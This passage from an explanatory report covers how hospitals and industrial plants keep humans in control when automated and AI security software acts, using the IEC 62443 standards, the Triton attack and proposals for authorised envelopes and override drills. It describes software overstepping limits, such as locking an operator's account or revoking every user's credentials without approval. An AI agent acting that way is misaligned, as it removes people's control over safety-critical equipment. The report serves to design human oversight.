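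Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds are the norm and that hospitals often teach them as correct practice. Their method is good at finding workarounds that a computer log would miss, but it can't show how many nurses share passwords or how often. The findings from logs and interviews are still consistent. Staff in Norway routinely used an official exception, and where the official route was slow or missing, staff devised their own workarounds.

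Shared logins also make automated security worse. Software that looks for stolen accounts will detect one account active at three computers, but that is normal for a shared login. The software must either raise many false alarms or learn to treat the pattern as normal, in which case it may miss a real thief. If it locks the account, everyone who shares it loses access together. The log will also record five people's work under one name, so a later reviewer can't tell who used emergency access. A hospital that plans to lock suspicious accounts automatically should therefore fix slow logins first. The proposed Security Rule would make automatic logoff mandatory, although hospitals could still choose a reasonable delay. A short delay on a busy ward would probably lead more staff to find ways around the logoff.

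### What if the software suspects the user or the machine?

Ordinary break-glass access assumes that the user is a genuine employee and that the login service works. A security action can invalidate either assumption. When software locks a doctor's account, the doctor never reaches the screen with the emergency button. When it isolates a computer, the button may still appear, but the computer can't contact the server that holds the record.

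Moving the emergency access button to the front of the login screen would let an intruder use it as easily as a nurse. The prospect of review deters employees, who could lose their jobs, but does little to deter a criminal abroad using someone else's account. Review also comes too late if the intruder has already spread ransomware. When an account is under suspicion, either something else has to provide the trust that a normal login provides, or emergency access has to be so narrow that trust matters less. Six remedies do one or the other, or avoid the computer altogether.

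| Remedy | When the account is locked | When the device is isolated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline credentials, such as a card that the computer can check by itself | Let the user sign in without the central login service | Open only what is stored on that computer | A thief can use them too, and cancelling them takes longer |
| A second clinician's confirmation | Supports the claim that a real employee is asking | Reconnects nothing by itself | The second person may be busy or approve out of habit |
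| Read-only access | Shows the record but allows no changes or orders | Works from a stored copy or another computer | An intruder can still read and copy |
| A list of protected devices | Does nothing for the account | Prevents the isolation or makes it narrower | The list goes out of date, and an intruder may hide on a listed device |
| Restoration by telephone | An analyst unlocks the account after an identity check | An analyst reconnects the device, or one function of it | It needs a working telephone and somebody to answer |
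| Paper procedures | Care continues without the account | Care continues without the device | They are slow and provide no live readings |

Offline credentials are the closest substitute for break-glass access and, if they carry wide powers, also the riskiest. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls permanent emergency accounts fundamentally flawed, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used an account with elevated access. It recommends emergency accounts with no standing permissions. Users must request temporary rights from several authorised people, and the security team is alerted immediately. This is sound advice for an engineer repairing a server, but on a ward at night there may not be enough authorised people to ask, and the service that grants temporary rights may also be down.

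Limiting what the credential opens is more practical for clinicians. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes limiting emergency access to the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. A digitally signed token specifies what the user may see and until when. A hospital could similarly give a locked-out doctor read-only access to one patient's allergies, current medicines and recent results for an hour. An impostor would gain little from that access and couldn't order a drug or reach another computer.

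When a clinician's account is locked, the quickest safe option is often to ask another doctor whose account still works. That doctor can open the record under their own name and read it aloud, or enter an order after checking it. This keeps the log accurate, whereas lending a password would record the locked-out clinician's actions under the colleague's name. If the software has locked many accounts at once, this fails too, and staff need the read-only copy or paper.

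### Back on the cardiac ward

When the software isolates the central workstation at 02:40, the nurse can no longer monitor the eight patients who have no bedside alarms. Break-glass access and offline credentials don't help, because neither can reopen the network connection that carries the heart signals. Read-only access to records would show yesterday's results but not live heart signals.

A protected device list would help most, because it could keep the screen from going dark in the first place. If the hospital had listed the workstation, the software could have blocked the 40 new connections and left the connections from the patients' transmitters open. Engineers would have to test this beforehand, since a display may need to send replies to keep receiving data.

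Failing that, somebody has to phone the analyst, pass the identity check and have the analyst reopen only the heart signals. If possible, a colleague from the next ward should make the call, because the nurse is needed elsewhere.

Suppose the nurse spends one minute on each of the eight patients, including the walk between rooms. A round takes eight minutes, so a cardiac arrest just after a check could go unnoticed for about seven. A second nurse would cut that to about three. Four portable monitors with their own alarms would do the same once attached, because only four patients would then need visits. This ward's "paper procedure" is therefore mostly equipment and people: a few portable monitors in a cupboard, an arrangement with the next ward, and a printed list of the patients who have no bedside alarm, since the screen that normally identifies them may be blank.

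The nurse needs these things even if the analyst answers at once. If the connections come from an intruder, they may be able to freeze or falsify the display, so a reconnected screen showing eight steady heartbeats could be wrong. Somebody should keep checking the patients or watching the portable monitors until the analyst knows whether the workstation is safe.

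## How do plant operators keep control when security systems act?

Break-glass access lets a clinician back in after a system has refused them. In a plant, restoring access this way may take too long, because a boiler keeps heating while the operator types a reason or waits for an analyst. Standards for operational technology (OT) therefore try to prevent operators from losing access in the first place. As a backup, plants have equipment that works without a login or a network.

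### Why does OT reverse office priorities?

Office security traditionally puts confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with the data), then availability. *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024), a paper from the industry alliance ISAGCA, gives the industrial order as safety, availability, integrity and confidentiality. A bank that suspects a theft of customer data can switch off the server, but a boiler stays hot and pressurised whatever happens to its computers, so somebody has to keep controlling it or shut it down in the right order.

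Even routine security measures can disrupt operations. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other federal bodies, warns that an ordinary network scan may knock an old device offline. It also describes digital signatures as generally safer than full encryption for OT messages, because operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages are still readable.

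The US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82r3; Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It adds that plants should control access strictly, but without hampering how people work with the machine.

The NIST rule doesn't settle every case, because an intruder at the controls impairs safety too. In CISA's examples, stopping the plant may limit the damage to lost money if an intruder has reached the safety network, but the plant may reasonably keep running if the intruder has reached only an engineering workstation disconnected from everything else. The rule does put the burden on whoever proposes an automatic lock to show what happens to the physical process when the lock is a mistake.

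### What can a plant use instead of a lockout?

NIST has a general catalogue of security controls for computer systems. Stouffer and colleagues' guide includes an "overlay" that adapts the catalogue to OT. If a control would do harm, the plant can instead use a compensating control, which reduces the same risk in another way. Three entries directly concern the operator's console.

| Office measure | Problem at the console | Substitute |
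|---|---|---|
| Lock an account after repeated failed logins | Operators stay logged in around the clock and may have to act at once | Record the failures and alert security staff, but keep the lock for accounts that continuous operation doesn't need |
| Lock the screen when nobody has touched it for a while | An emergency may need an immediate response | Put the screen in a room that only authorised people can enter |
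| Quarantine a file that looks malicious | The file may belong to a program that runs the process | Notify somebody and leave the file in place |

All three substitutes rely on a locked door or a person, so they are only as reliable as that door or person. Suppose a console accepts a four-digit code and never locks. Someone at the keyboard who tries one code every five seconds would need about 14 hours to try all 10,000, and a colleague would probably notice. A program making 100 attempts a second over the network would need 100 seconds. Removing the lockout is therefore reasonable for a login that works only inside the control room, but reckless for one that also accepts remote connections.

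Lockouts can also help an attacker, because anyone who can reach the login screen can type wrong passwords until the operator's account locks. A manual from PLCnext, a brand of industrial controllers, warns that blocking a user after a password-guessing attack would keep that user out even in an emergency. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Use Policies* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, advises plants to consider lockouts in relation to equipment that may affect safety and availability.

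But the operator at the gas-fired power station typed the right password, and the playbook locked the account anyway because the commands looked unusual. A plant may have turned off lockouts after failed logins years ago, then bought a security product that locks accounts for unusual behaviour. The engineers who turned off the original lockouts may not know about the new product.

### Which functions must survive a security action?

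IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, has a broader rule that would cover this case. It defines an essential function as one needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the plant's equipment. ISAGCA lists the essential functions as the safety instrumented function, the control function, and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. Locking an operator's account can therefore remove an essential function even while the boiler's automatic controls keep working.

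Part 3-3 of the series covers whole control systems. Its clause 4.2 forbids security measures that adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability system, unless a risk assessment supports them. It then sets more specific constraints:

- Access controls must not prevent essential functions from operating.
- Accounts used for essential functions must not be locked out, even temporarily.
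- Identity checks must not stop the safety instrumented system from acting.
- Essential functions must continue when the network boundary closes.

The last constraint depends on how the standard divides a network into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the channels between them. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that the strongest controls belong at the boundaries, so that an intruder in the corporate office can't easily move into a substation's control room. *Market Research on IIoT Standard Compliance Monitoring Providers* (2023) describes two stricter options in part 3-3 of the standard. The plant can isolate its control network when an attacker has compromised a zone, and the boundary can close automatically when its protection fails.

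Closing the boundary is therefore a legitimate security action, as long as everything essential is already inside. Plants can overlook something essential, such as the server that checks operators' passwords. If that server is in the office network, closing the boundary at 2:00 leaves the night shift logged in but locks out the morning shift. CISA advises plants not to connect their office and OT login systems directly, and to design each zone to depend as little as possible on outside networks.

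Under the exception for risk assessments, a plant may decide that a security measure can halt production, but not that it can remove protection and endanger people or the environment. BIS's *Industrial Communication Networks*, an Indian synopsis of part 3-3, adds that a security action may sometimes temporarily interrupt a nonessential function, and that engineering support counts as nonessential in some facilities. If the power station is one of them, the software could disconnect an engineer who works from home, but not the operator watching the boiler.

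CENELEC, the European standards body, is revising part of the series. Its draft amendment *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) would align part 4-2, which covers individual components such as controllers and operator panels, with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. CENELEC held a public enquiry on the draft from 21 March to 20 May. The draft still requires components meant for larger systems to respect those systems' essential functions, and it cites clause 4 of part 3-3 as the example. A separate project, *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019/prAA*, which CENELEC approved in June 2024, would amend part 3-3 itself.

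The draft for components is inconsistent about lockout. Its guidance advises against automatic lockout where operators must respond immediately to emergencies, and calls it essential that identity checks not prevent local emergency actions. But under its product assessment criteria, every login function should deny access after too many failed attempts, with no exception for operator consoles. A manufacturer could therefore pass the assessment with a panel that locks operators out. The guidance implies that a plant can leave the limit on failed attempts disabled, so buyers should check that their panel allows this.

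The draft also describes a supervisor override, which lets a supervisor give an operator wider powers for a set time or sequence of events without closing the operator's session. The two lower security levels don't require it. The override would help an operator who lacked permission for an emergency command, as long as a supervisor was on shift and the operator's session was still open.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a plant complies with any of this. IEC 62443 binds a plant only if a law, regulator or contract requires it. A cloud service that locks accounts through the login server may not count as part of the control system, in which case nobody may have checked it against clause 4.2.

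### Engineering that keeps the operator in command

The most reliable way to stop security software from interfering with a plant is to give it no way to send data to the plant's systems. A network tap copies passing traffic to the monitoring software without carrying anything back. A data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, does the same at the boundary between two networks. Software behind either device can raise an alarm about an operator's odd commands, but a person has to decide what to do. The software can't stop a real intruder either, so the alarm has to reach somebody who can.

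Better detection reduces the number of times anyone has to choose. CISA describes two methods. In baseline detection, software learns normal behaviour over a period that has to include every operating mode, which for the power station means start-ups, shutdowns and failed pumps as well as quiet nights. In specification-based detection, engineers define the valid behaviours in advance, much as they would for a simple safety system. They could specify that when a feedwater pump trips, an operator will start the standby pump and turn down the burners, so the operator's commands would match a known emergency. But an intruder who knew the specification could wait for a pump to fail, or cause the failure, and then hide among the expected commands.

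Local manual control bypasses the network. A pump may have a panel beside it with a switch for automatic or manual operation, and its start button may be wired directly to the motor. Someone at the panel can then start the pump even if every account at the station is locked. Running a whole boiler this way is harder because it needs several people with radios who have practised coordinating the work.

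The next layer, the safety instrumented system, can shut off the burners even when an intruder misuses the main controls. CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network, and ISAGCA notes that safety may require separating them physically, not just through software.

Many controllers also have a physical key switch. In the "run" position, the controller carries out its existing program, and in the "program" position, it accepts a new one. Whoever holds the key decides which position to use, and a remote intruder can't turn the switch.

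### How did Triton get past the key?

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They took over an engineering workstation used to program the plant's safety controllers, which were Schneider Electric Triconex models. From there they loaded malware, now known as Triton or Trisis, into the controllers. The controllers had key switches, but somebody had left the key in the "program" position.

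The controllers then detected a fault and shut the process down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The safety system protected the plant only because the intruders had made a mistake. If their code had worked, they could have left the plant running with safety controllers that no longer responded to danger. Turning the key back might not have helped by then, because part of the malware was built to accept further changes whatever the key's position.

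The Triton attack shows that access that lets someone reprogram a safety system also lets them disable it. Engineers need that access for maintenance, just as operators need overrides for emergencies. The weakness at the Saudi plant was that reprogramming access meant for occasional use by someone on site had stayed open to anyone who could reach the workstation. Triton is only one attack by a capable group, so we can't infer from it how often such attacks will succeed.

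A plant can make this less likely by raising an alarm in the control room whenever a key leaves the "run" position, and by disconnecting the engineering workstation when nobody is using it. It can also separate permission to fall back to a safer mode from permission to change the program. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a scheme in which an operator may trigger an emergency fallback but can't modify the code that optimises the process. Someone who stole that operator's password could interrupt production but couldn't quietly rewrite the controls.

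The same goes for the release button in a security product, which is harder to abuse if it works only from the control room.

### What may AI decide in a plant?

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cybersecurity centre, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its central principle is that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. Unlike the EU AI Act, the guidance is not legally binding, but it is more specific about plants.

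The agencies are firmest about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many AI agents, which they write "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. These models can invent plausible but false information. They also usually have some built-in randomness, so the same input may produce different responses. That is a problem for plant engineers, who like to test a safety function by checking that the same conditions produce the same result.

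An AI agent in the SOC that can lock a control-room account can affect physical safety, because the lock could prevent an operator from starting a pump. Although most of the guidance concerns AI that predicts equipment failures or adjusts a process, a vendor would have a weak argument that such an agent falls outside the warning because it makes security decisions.

The agencies accept some automation but recommend limiting how much AI actively controls OT without a human in the loop. They urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want plants to compare the number of false positives with that of real events. If only one event in a thousand is real, as in the earlier calculation, even an accurate detector would mostly interrupt legitimate work.

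Plants also need a way to bypass or replace the AI when it fails, and to return to conventional automation or manual operation. For security software, a useful bypass would stop it from acting but leave its alarms on. Otherwise, an operator who disables a faulty product during a boiler emergency also loses its warnings about any real intruder. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest writing control over embedded AI features into the contract, including the conditions for disabling them. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, so that an operator could see at once that the AI, and not someone in the SOC, had locked an account.

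CISA and its partners covered security responses in more detail in their April 2026 guide to zero trust, an approach that does not trust users or devices just because they are inside the network. Systems instead check identity and context repeatedly. Applied literally, this would challenge operators most often when they were behaving most unusually. The guide calls blanket use of office-style zero trust in operational technology neither reasonable nor feasible.

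The agencies want plants to define carefully what automated responses may block, because blocking may interfere with operators' work or with safety-critical processes. Plants should also decide in advance when and where to disconnect systems and who is authorised to do it. Before isolating anything, the security team should work out with operators which functions can continue and for how long. The agencies suggest that isolating systems at a defined boundary inside the network may sometimes be a better first step than disconnecting all operational technology (OT).

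The guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable". Plants need documented procedures for it and possibly break-glass accounts, which should be short-lived and strictly audited. Hospitals use the same method, but a plant can tie the account to a particular console behind a locked door, whereas clinicians need to reach records from all over a building. The guide doesn't specify how quickly emergency access must work, although speed is its most important feature for the boiler.

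### When can an operator set security aside?

American nuclear regulations are an unusually clear example of written authority. Under 10 CFR 50.54, a nuclear plant's licensee may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if immediate action is needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

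The rule on physical protection, 10 CFR 73.55, applies the same test to security. In such an emergency, the plant may suspend security measures with a senior operator's approval and must reinstate them as soon as conditions permit. The person who can suspend security is therefore qualified to run the reactor. Requiring approval beforehand also makes it harder to blame a junior employee afterwards.

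The rule is mainly about guards, gates and barriers, and a guard can open a gate when told to. Software may have no equivalent, and a senior operator with full legal authority to suspend an account lock can't do so without a working way to release it. The regulation supplies authority and requires competence, two of the five conditions for control, but the plant has to supply a third, the means.

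A gas-fired station has no licensed senior operators of this kind, but it could add a similar rule to its procedures. The shift supervisor would be allowed to suspend a security restriction when equipment or people are in immediate danger and no other action would work in time. The supervisor would have to tell the SOC at once, and the restriction would return when the danger had passed.

### The locked operator account

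Suppose the water in the station's boiler is 30 centimetres above the level at which the safety system shuts off the burners, and is falling by 5 centimetres a minute:

Time to shutdown = 30 ÷ 5 = 6 minutes

The standby pump needs two minutes to start and stop the fall, so the operator must give the command within four minutes. The playbook now locks the account. The operator needs one minute to reach the remote analyst, two to pass the identity check, one to get the account unlocked, and one to sign in and find the right screen. Even though everyone acts promptly, the operator gives the command after five minutes, one minute too late.

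The second console doesn't help because the operator was using the same account there. A colleague with a separate account could start the pump in seconds. If the colleague is out in the plant, they might reach the pump's local panel in three minutes and start it by hand. That is just fast enough, provided they know which pump has failed and their radio doesn't depend on the network that the software is isolating.

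It would be better not to lock the account, which Clause 4.2 already prohibits because the operator needs the account to view and manipulate the boiler. The software could instead close every remote connection to the two consoles, block changes to the controllers' programs, and sound an alarm in the control room and the SOC. The operator can then still use the console to start the pump. The analyst calls the control room and asks whether the person at the console is giving the commands, which the operator can answer while working.

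Cutting remote connections also shuts out an intruder who is using the operator's password from outside. It might have stopped the attackers in Ukraine in 2015, who worked remotely, without taking the controls away from the staff. It would not stop malicious software already running on the console. The operator would then see commands that nobody in the room had given, and would have to leave the screen and use the local panels, with the safety system as a backstop. If there were signs that the intruder had also reached the safety network, the operator should shut the boiler down while an orderly shutdown was still possible.

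Under this arrangement, an employee at the console who wants to damage the boiler can still try, a risk that the account lock would have reduced. The station has to rely on the control-room door, a second person in the room and the safety system to limit what that employee can do.

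## How are the limits of automated action set and tested?

At the power station, security software may close remote connections to the consoles but may not lock the operator's account. The software can follow these limits only if someone writes them down precisely, and the written version is called the authorised envelope. The plant also has to test in advance whether the software stays inside the envelope and whether a person can step in when the software makes a mistake.

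In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose a method for writing and auditing envelopes. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under declared conditions, such as certain roads and weather. They argue that existing AI and cybersecurity rules leave basic questions open at the moment software acts. An investigator may be unable to tell whether the software had permission to isolate a machine, whether a qualified person could have stopped it, or whether anyone had practised reversing the isolation.

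### Writing the envelope

Kang and colleagues define the envelope mathematically:

Envelope ⊆ assets × times × data × responses

The multiplication signs mean every possible combination. Four kinds of equipment, three kinds of time period, two levels of data sensitivity and five responses give 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations, and the envelope is the set the organisation allows. A hospital can therefore let software isolate an office laptop at any hour but never a ward workstation. A plain list of approved responses couldn't make that distinction, because isolation would be approved either in every case or in none.

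In one worked example, an ordinary company lets the software send alerts, slow down traffic and isolate single machines that no live service depends on. Two people must approve isolating anything that serves customers. When the software lacks current information about planned maintenance, it may only make suggestions. It may never revoke everyone's passwords at once.

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose a similar document for power grids. Theirs also sets a time limit, after which a person must renew the action, and defines a safe state for the software to enter if its sensors fail or its confidence drops. It lists equipment that the software may not alter without emergency authority, such as protection relays, which disconnect faulty parts of a grid.

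Small envelopes for the two running examples could combine both proposals.

| Part of the envelope | Ward workstation | Plant operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | The central monitoring workstation and its network connections | The account and the two control-room consoles |
| Times | All hours, but alerts only during announced maintenance | All hours, including process upsets, but alerts only during planned remote work |
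| Data that must keep flowing | Heart signals from the patients' transmitters | Process readings and the operator's commands |
| Responses allowed | Alert the SOC and block connections to devices the workstation has never contacted | Sound an alarm, close remote connections and block changes to controllers' programs |
| Responses forbidden without approval | Isolate the workstation | Lock the account or end its session |
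| Time limit | One hour, unless an analyst renews the block | One hour, unless the shift supervisor and the SOC renew it |
| If the software fails | Alerts only | Alarms only |

Kang and colleagues use the data part to rank information by sensitivity, which mainly protects privacy. In the table, the data part instead covers data that people need continuously, because the nurse's problem is losing the heart signals rather than someone else reading them.

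With this envelope, the software would block the workstation's 40 unusual connections at 02:40 and leave the heart display alone. If the connections came from the technician's maintenance program, the maintenance would fail and someone would have to reschedule it. If they came from an intruder, the block would slow the attack but not remove the intruder from the workstation, so an analyst would still have to investigate within the hour.

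The limits on automated action can also change with circumstances. Kang and colleagues would let software temporarily isolate a normally protected machine if the signs of ransomware are severe and a recent integrity check has succeeded. A hospital could also tighten the limits this way, for instance by letting the software isolate the workstation only when every patient has a bedside alarm. Rules that loosen the limits need more care, because an attacker who can imitate severe ransomware could trick the software into disconnecting hospital equipment.

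Yazdinejad and colleagues would have the software ask a person, or reduce its own powers, if any one of four things happens:

- The action has lasted longer than its time limit.
- The software's confidence is too low.
- The risk from the action is too high.
- The effects outside the organisation are too large.

The ward's original playbook checked only the software's confidence score. Under the four-part rule, the risk to the eight patients without bedside alarms would exceed any sensible threshold, so the software would need a person's approval however high its confidence score. Yazdinejad and colleagues illustrate their rule with a stylised grid scenario but don't test it, so their paper can't show how often the thresholds would interrupt people unnecessarily.

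### Which actions are really reversible?

Kang and colleagues give the software four control states, which determine how much it may do by itself:

- Advisory: the software proposes an action and a person decides.
- Reversible: the software acts alone, but rollback must be possible within a set time.
- High-impact: the software takes serious actions that someone authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards.
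- Halt: the software is suspended and keeps only minimal powers.

Alarms, overrides or a failed update can move the software from one state to another. The organisation using it also has duties in each of the first three states. If it lets the software take reversible actions, it must assess the risks and provide logs, rollback and a way to override the software. For high-impact actions, it also needs independent testing, formal authorisation and money set aside to cover damage.

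One example of a reversible action is isolating a single machine and reconnecting it within minutes. This standard has a serious weakness for hospitals, because it also counts isolating a ward's monitoring workstation as reversible. Reconnecting the workstation restores the display but can't help a patient whose heart stopped in the meantime. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers reversibility the most important test of whether to automate an action, but warns that physical systems need separate treatment because their effects often can't be undone.

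A hospital or plant should therefore call an action reversible only if it can undo the effects on people and equipment, or if something else performs the missing function during rollback. Isolating the workstation might count as reversible once all eight patients had portable monitors with their own alarms.

### How likely is an override in time?

Organisations often say that a person can override their security software. Kang and colleagues quantify this as the intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person overrides an action within a set time. An organisation can estimate it from records of staff response times, tests of the override channel and proof that someone was on call.

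Suppose a hospital runs 200 drills and analysts override the software in time in 170 of them. Suppose also that the override channel, perhaps a telephone line and a release command, works 95% of the time:

- Timely overrides when the channel works: 170 ÷ 200 = 0.85
- Allowing for channel failures: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The second step is right only if the hospital counted channel failures separately. If a dead telephone caused some of the 30 failed drills, multiplying by 0.95 would count those failures twice. The calculation also assumes that the channel works as well during an attack as in a drill, which is doubtful if the phones use the network under attack.

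Two hundred drills also leave some uncertainty, with a 95% range of about 0.80 to 0.90 around the 0.85 estimate, even if the drills resemble real emergencies. A bigger problem is that an average can hide poor results at night. If analysts succeeded in 140 of 150 daytime drills but only 30 of 50 at night, the total would still be 170. The night figure, which applies to the ward's emergency at 02:40, would be 0.60, or 0.57 after allowing for channel failures. Kang and colleagues define the probability for a particular time and control state, so a hospital that reports one yearly average isn't really using their measure.

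The result also depends on the time limit. At the power station, the operator had four minutes to start the standby pump but needed five to get the account unlocked. If every drill took five minutes, the intervention probability would be 0 with a four-minute limit and 1 with a six-minute limit. The limit has to be based on how much time the boiler allows, and the people who run the SOC shouldn't choose it to suit their own response times.

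The measure also leaves out whether the override was right. An analyst who releases every isolated machine within seconds would score close to 1, yet would reconnect every intruder. Ghanem suggests planting known faults to see whether reviewers catch them, and comparing how often people override the automated system with how often it is wrong. A hospital could make half of its drills simulated attacks and half false alarms, without telling the analysts which is which. It could then report the share of decisions made in time and the share made correctly.

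### What do engineers have to build?

To override an action properly, a person has to know what it will do. Kang and colleagues want the display to show the proposed action, the equipment affected, the software's uncertainty, whether the action is inside the envelope and whether rollback is available. On the ward, a warning that 24 patients' heart rhythms will disappear from the screen, and that eight of those patients have no other alarm, would be better than "Isolate Windows workstation?" Someone has to keep the information about patients and alarms up to date, because security software can't discover it from network traffic.

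Kang and colleagues also set a pass mark for speed, which requires at least 95% of overrides to arrive within the time limit. The hospital with 170 timely overrides in 200 drills would fail, since it would need at least 190. They let each organisation adjust its pass marks, so an auditor should check whether a hospital set its own before or after seeing the results.

#### Two people's approval

The most serious actions need two approvals when they affect accounts, services that customers use, or rules shared across organisations. This prevents one tired analyst from locking out a hospital, but it is slower. If each approver independently has an 85% chance of answering in time, both will do so about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Dual approval therefore suits actions that can wait, and the organisation should still let one qualified person stop the software.

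A second AI model is a weaker safeguard than a second person, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem measures this with a coincident-failure ratio, which divides the rate at which two checks fail together by the rate expected if they were independent. Suppose one model wrongly proposes isolating 1% of harmless machines, and a second, shown harmless machines at random, would wrongly approve isolating 1% of them. If their errors are independent, the two models together will wrongly isolate one harmless machine in 10,000. If the ratio is 20, they will wrongly isolate one in 500.

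Ghanem cites research by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different AI models often failed the same tests. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that would have been expected if their errors were independent. The figure comes from programming tasks and doesn't apply to security alerts, but the result is a good reason not to assume that two vendors' products make independent errors.

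#### Logs

Kang and colleagues want the software to send its records to a store it can't alter, preferably through a one-way connection such as a data diode. The records include the original alert, the software's confidence, the options it considered, the commands it issued and any override. They also include the versions of the model, its instructions and the playbook, so investigators can tell whether an update caused a mistake.

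An organisation passes the test if at least 95% of the required records are available after an incident. It could pass with 19 records out of 20 even if the missing one was the record showing whether the software had information about the planned maintenance. A hospital should therefore name a few records that must always be available.

#### Rollback and halting

Each playbook must specify how to undo its action, including the order of recovery and how to confirm that everything works again. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority to take that action until it passes a new test. This rule is one of the most useful in the paper because it attaches a consequence to failed rehearsals.

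The rehearsal has to continue until the people who need the equipment can use it again. Suppose a switch reconnects the ward's workstation in 20 seconds, but the display takes another four minutes to find all the patients' transmitters. A network engineer might record a rollback time of 20 seconds, even though the nurse has to wait more than four minutes to monitor every patient again.

Kang and colleagues also require two independent channels through which a qualified operator can halt the software. If each works 95% of the time, both will fail 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But two buttons on the same network aren't independent, so one channel could be a command from the SOC and the other a physical switch that disconnects the security software.

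Stopping the software doesn't necessarily undo what it has already done. If someone stops it after it has isolated a workstation from the network, the workstation may stay offline until an analyst reconnects it. Drills should therefore test stopping the software and reversing its actions together.

### Two invented failures

Kang and colleagues apply their method to two scenarios. In one, software wrongly classifies an approved data transfer as ransomware because the program carrying it out is renaming large numbers of files on an important server. The software isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that other programs use, which disrupts a service for customers.

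This action fails the envelope test because the software had no information about the planned transfer. It passes the tests for logs, override speed and rollback. When the software lacks such information, Kang and colleagues would have it only give advice. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates a machine.

Their classification of this scenario is questionable. They treat the whole response as reversible, but elsewhere they list freezing such an account on a critical system as a high-impact action. If the response was high-impact and affected customers, it needed two approvals, and the scenario doesn't mention any. The same incident could therefore pass or fail the human oversight test depending on how the response is labelled, so an organisation has to decide on the labels before an incident happens.

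In the other scenario, maintenance causes computer clocks to drift apart. Some login codes depend on the time, so the system starts rejecting codes from legitimate users. The software misclassifies the failures as an attack that tries many stolen passwords, and revokes the credentials of everyone in the organisation before alerting a person. This response fails both the envelope test and the human oversight test.

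In a hospital, the same mistake would lock out every doctor and nurse at once. Kang and colleagues would no longer let the software revoke everyone's credentials by itself. It could slow down login attempts, block their source or ask for further proof of identity. They also fault the lack of any cap on the damage. A hospital could limit the software to, for example, three locked accounts in ten minutes, after which it must wait for a person.

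Kang and colleagues state that their evaluation is analytic and that they did not measure a working SOC. The passes and failures follow from the assumptions they built into the scenarios. A stronger test would be to give several auditors the records of a real incident and see whether they reach the same verdict.

An organisation can collect some evidence of its own by running the software in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have done without doing it. Suppose a hospital does this for 90 nights and the software never proposes isolating the ward's workstation by mistake. That sounds reassuring, but if mistakes on different nights are independent, the result is still compatible with one mistaken isolation every 30 nights or so:

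Upper 95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ 90 ≈ 3.3% per night

Three quiet months might also include no unannounced maintenance. The hospital should therefore replay unusual events too, and the power station should replay pump failures and start-ups.

### Who is missing from the responsibility records?

Kang and colleagues propose recording each organisation's role, authority and duties, along with evidence that it carried out those duties. The organisation that uses the software writes the envelope and rehearses overrides, and its evidence includes the drill records. The vendor discloses known limits and provides timely updates. An outside SOC contractor monitors the system and preserves its data. After an incident, investigators use these records to find out which safeguard failed and who could have prevented it.

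They also propose a score for how strongly an action points to failures by the organisation that uses the software:

Score = α × (outside the envelope) + β × (1 − intervention probability) + γ × (due care missing)

The first and last brackets are 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. With all three weights set to 1, the score for isolating the ward's workstation outside the envelope is 1 + 0.19 + 0 = 1.19, if the intervention probability is 0.81 and all other duties are met. Due care here means meeting seven conditions, including a declared envelope, independent testing, rehearsed overrides and prompt incident reports. Meeting them doesn't give the organisation legal immunity, and the score isn't meant for calculating damages.

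The score helps organise an investigation, but it does not reflect how much harm the action caused. Isolating a spare computer and isolating the ward's workstation could both score 1.19. Each organisation or regulator also chooses the weights, so comparing two hospitals' scores would mean little unless they used the same weights.

The records also have a more basic gap. Kang and colleagues list security supervisors, vendors, contractors, cloud companies, insurers and authorities, but not the nurses and plant operators who depend on the equipment. A hospital could pass every test without giving the ward any say. It should add an entry for the ward to its records. The entry should give the ward the authority to demand the heart signals back and a duty to report which patients lack bedside alarms, and it should list call logs and drill results as evidence.

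### Different scales of autonomy

Other proposals divide autonomy differently, and the scales match only roughly. Ghanem uses five levels, from fully manual work to software that acts without supervision. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), which draws on work on ships and aircraft at the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses three levels.

| What happens | Four control states | Five levels | Three levels |
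|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work, and software may supply information | No equivalent | 0, manual | Low |
| Software proposes and a person acts | Advisory | 1, advisory | No clear equivalent |
| Software acts after approval | Advisory | 2, approved | Medium, for some actions |
| Software acts alone within agreed limits | Reversible or high-impact | 3, bounded | Medium, for other actions |
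| Software acts without supervision | No equivalent | 4, full | High |

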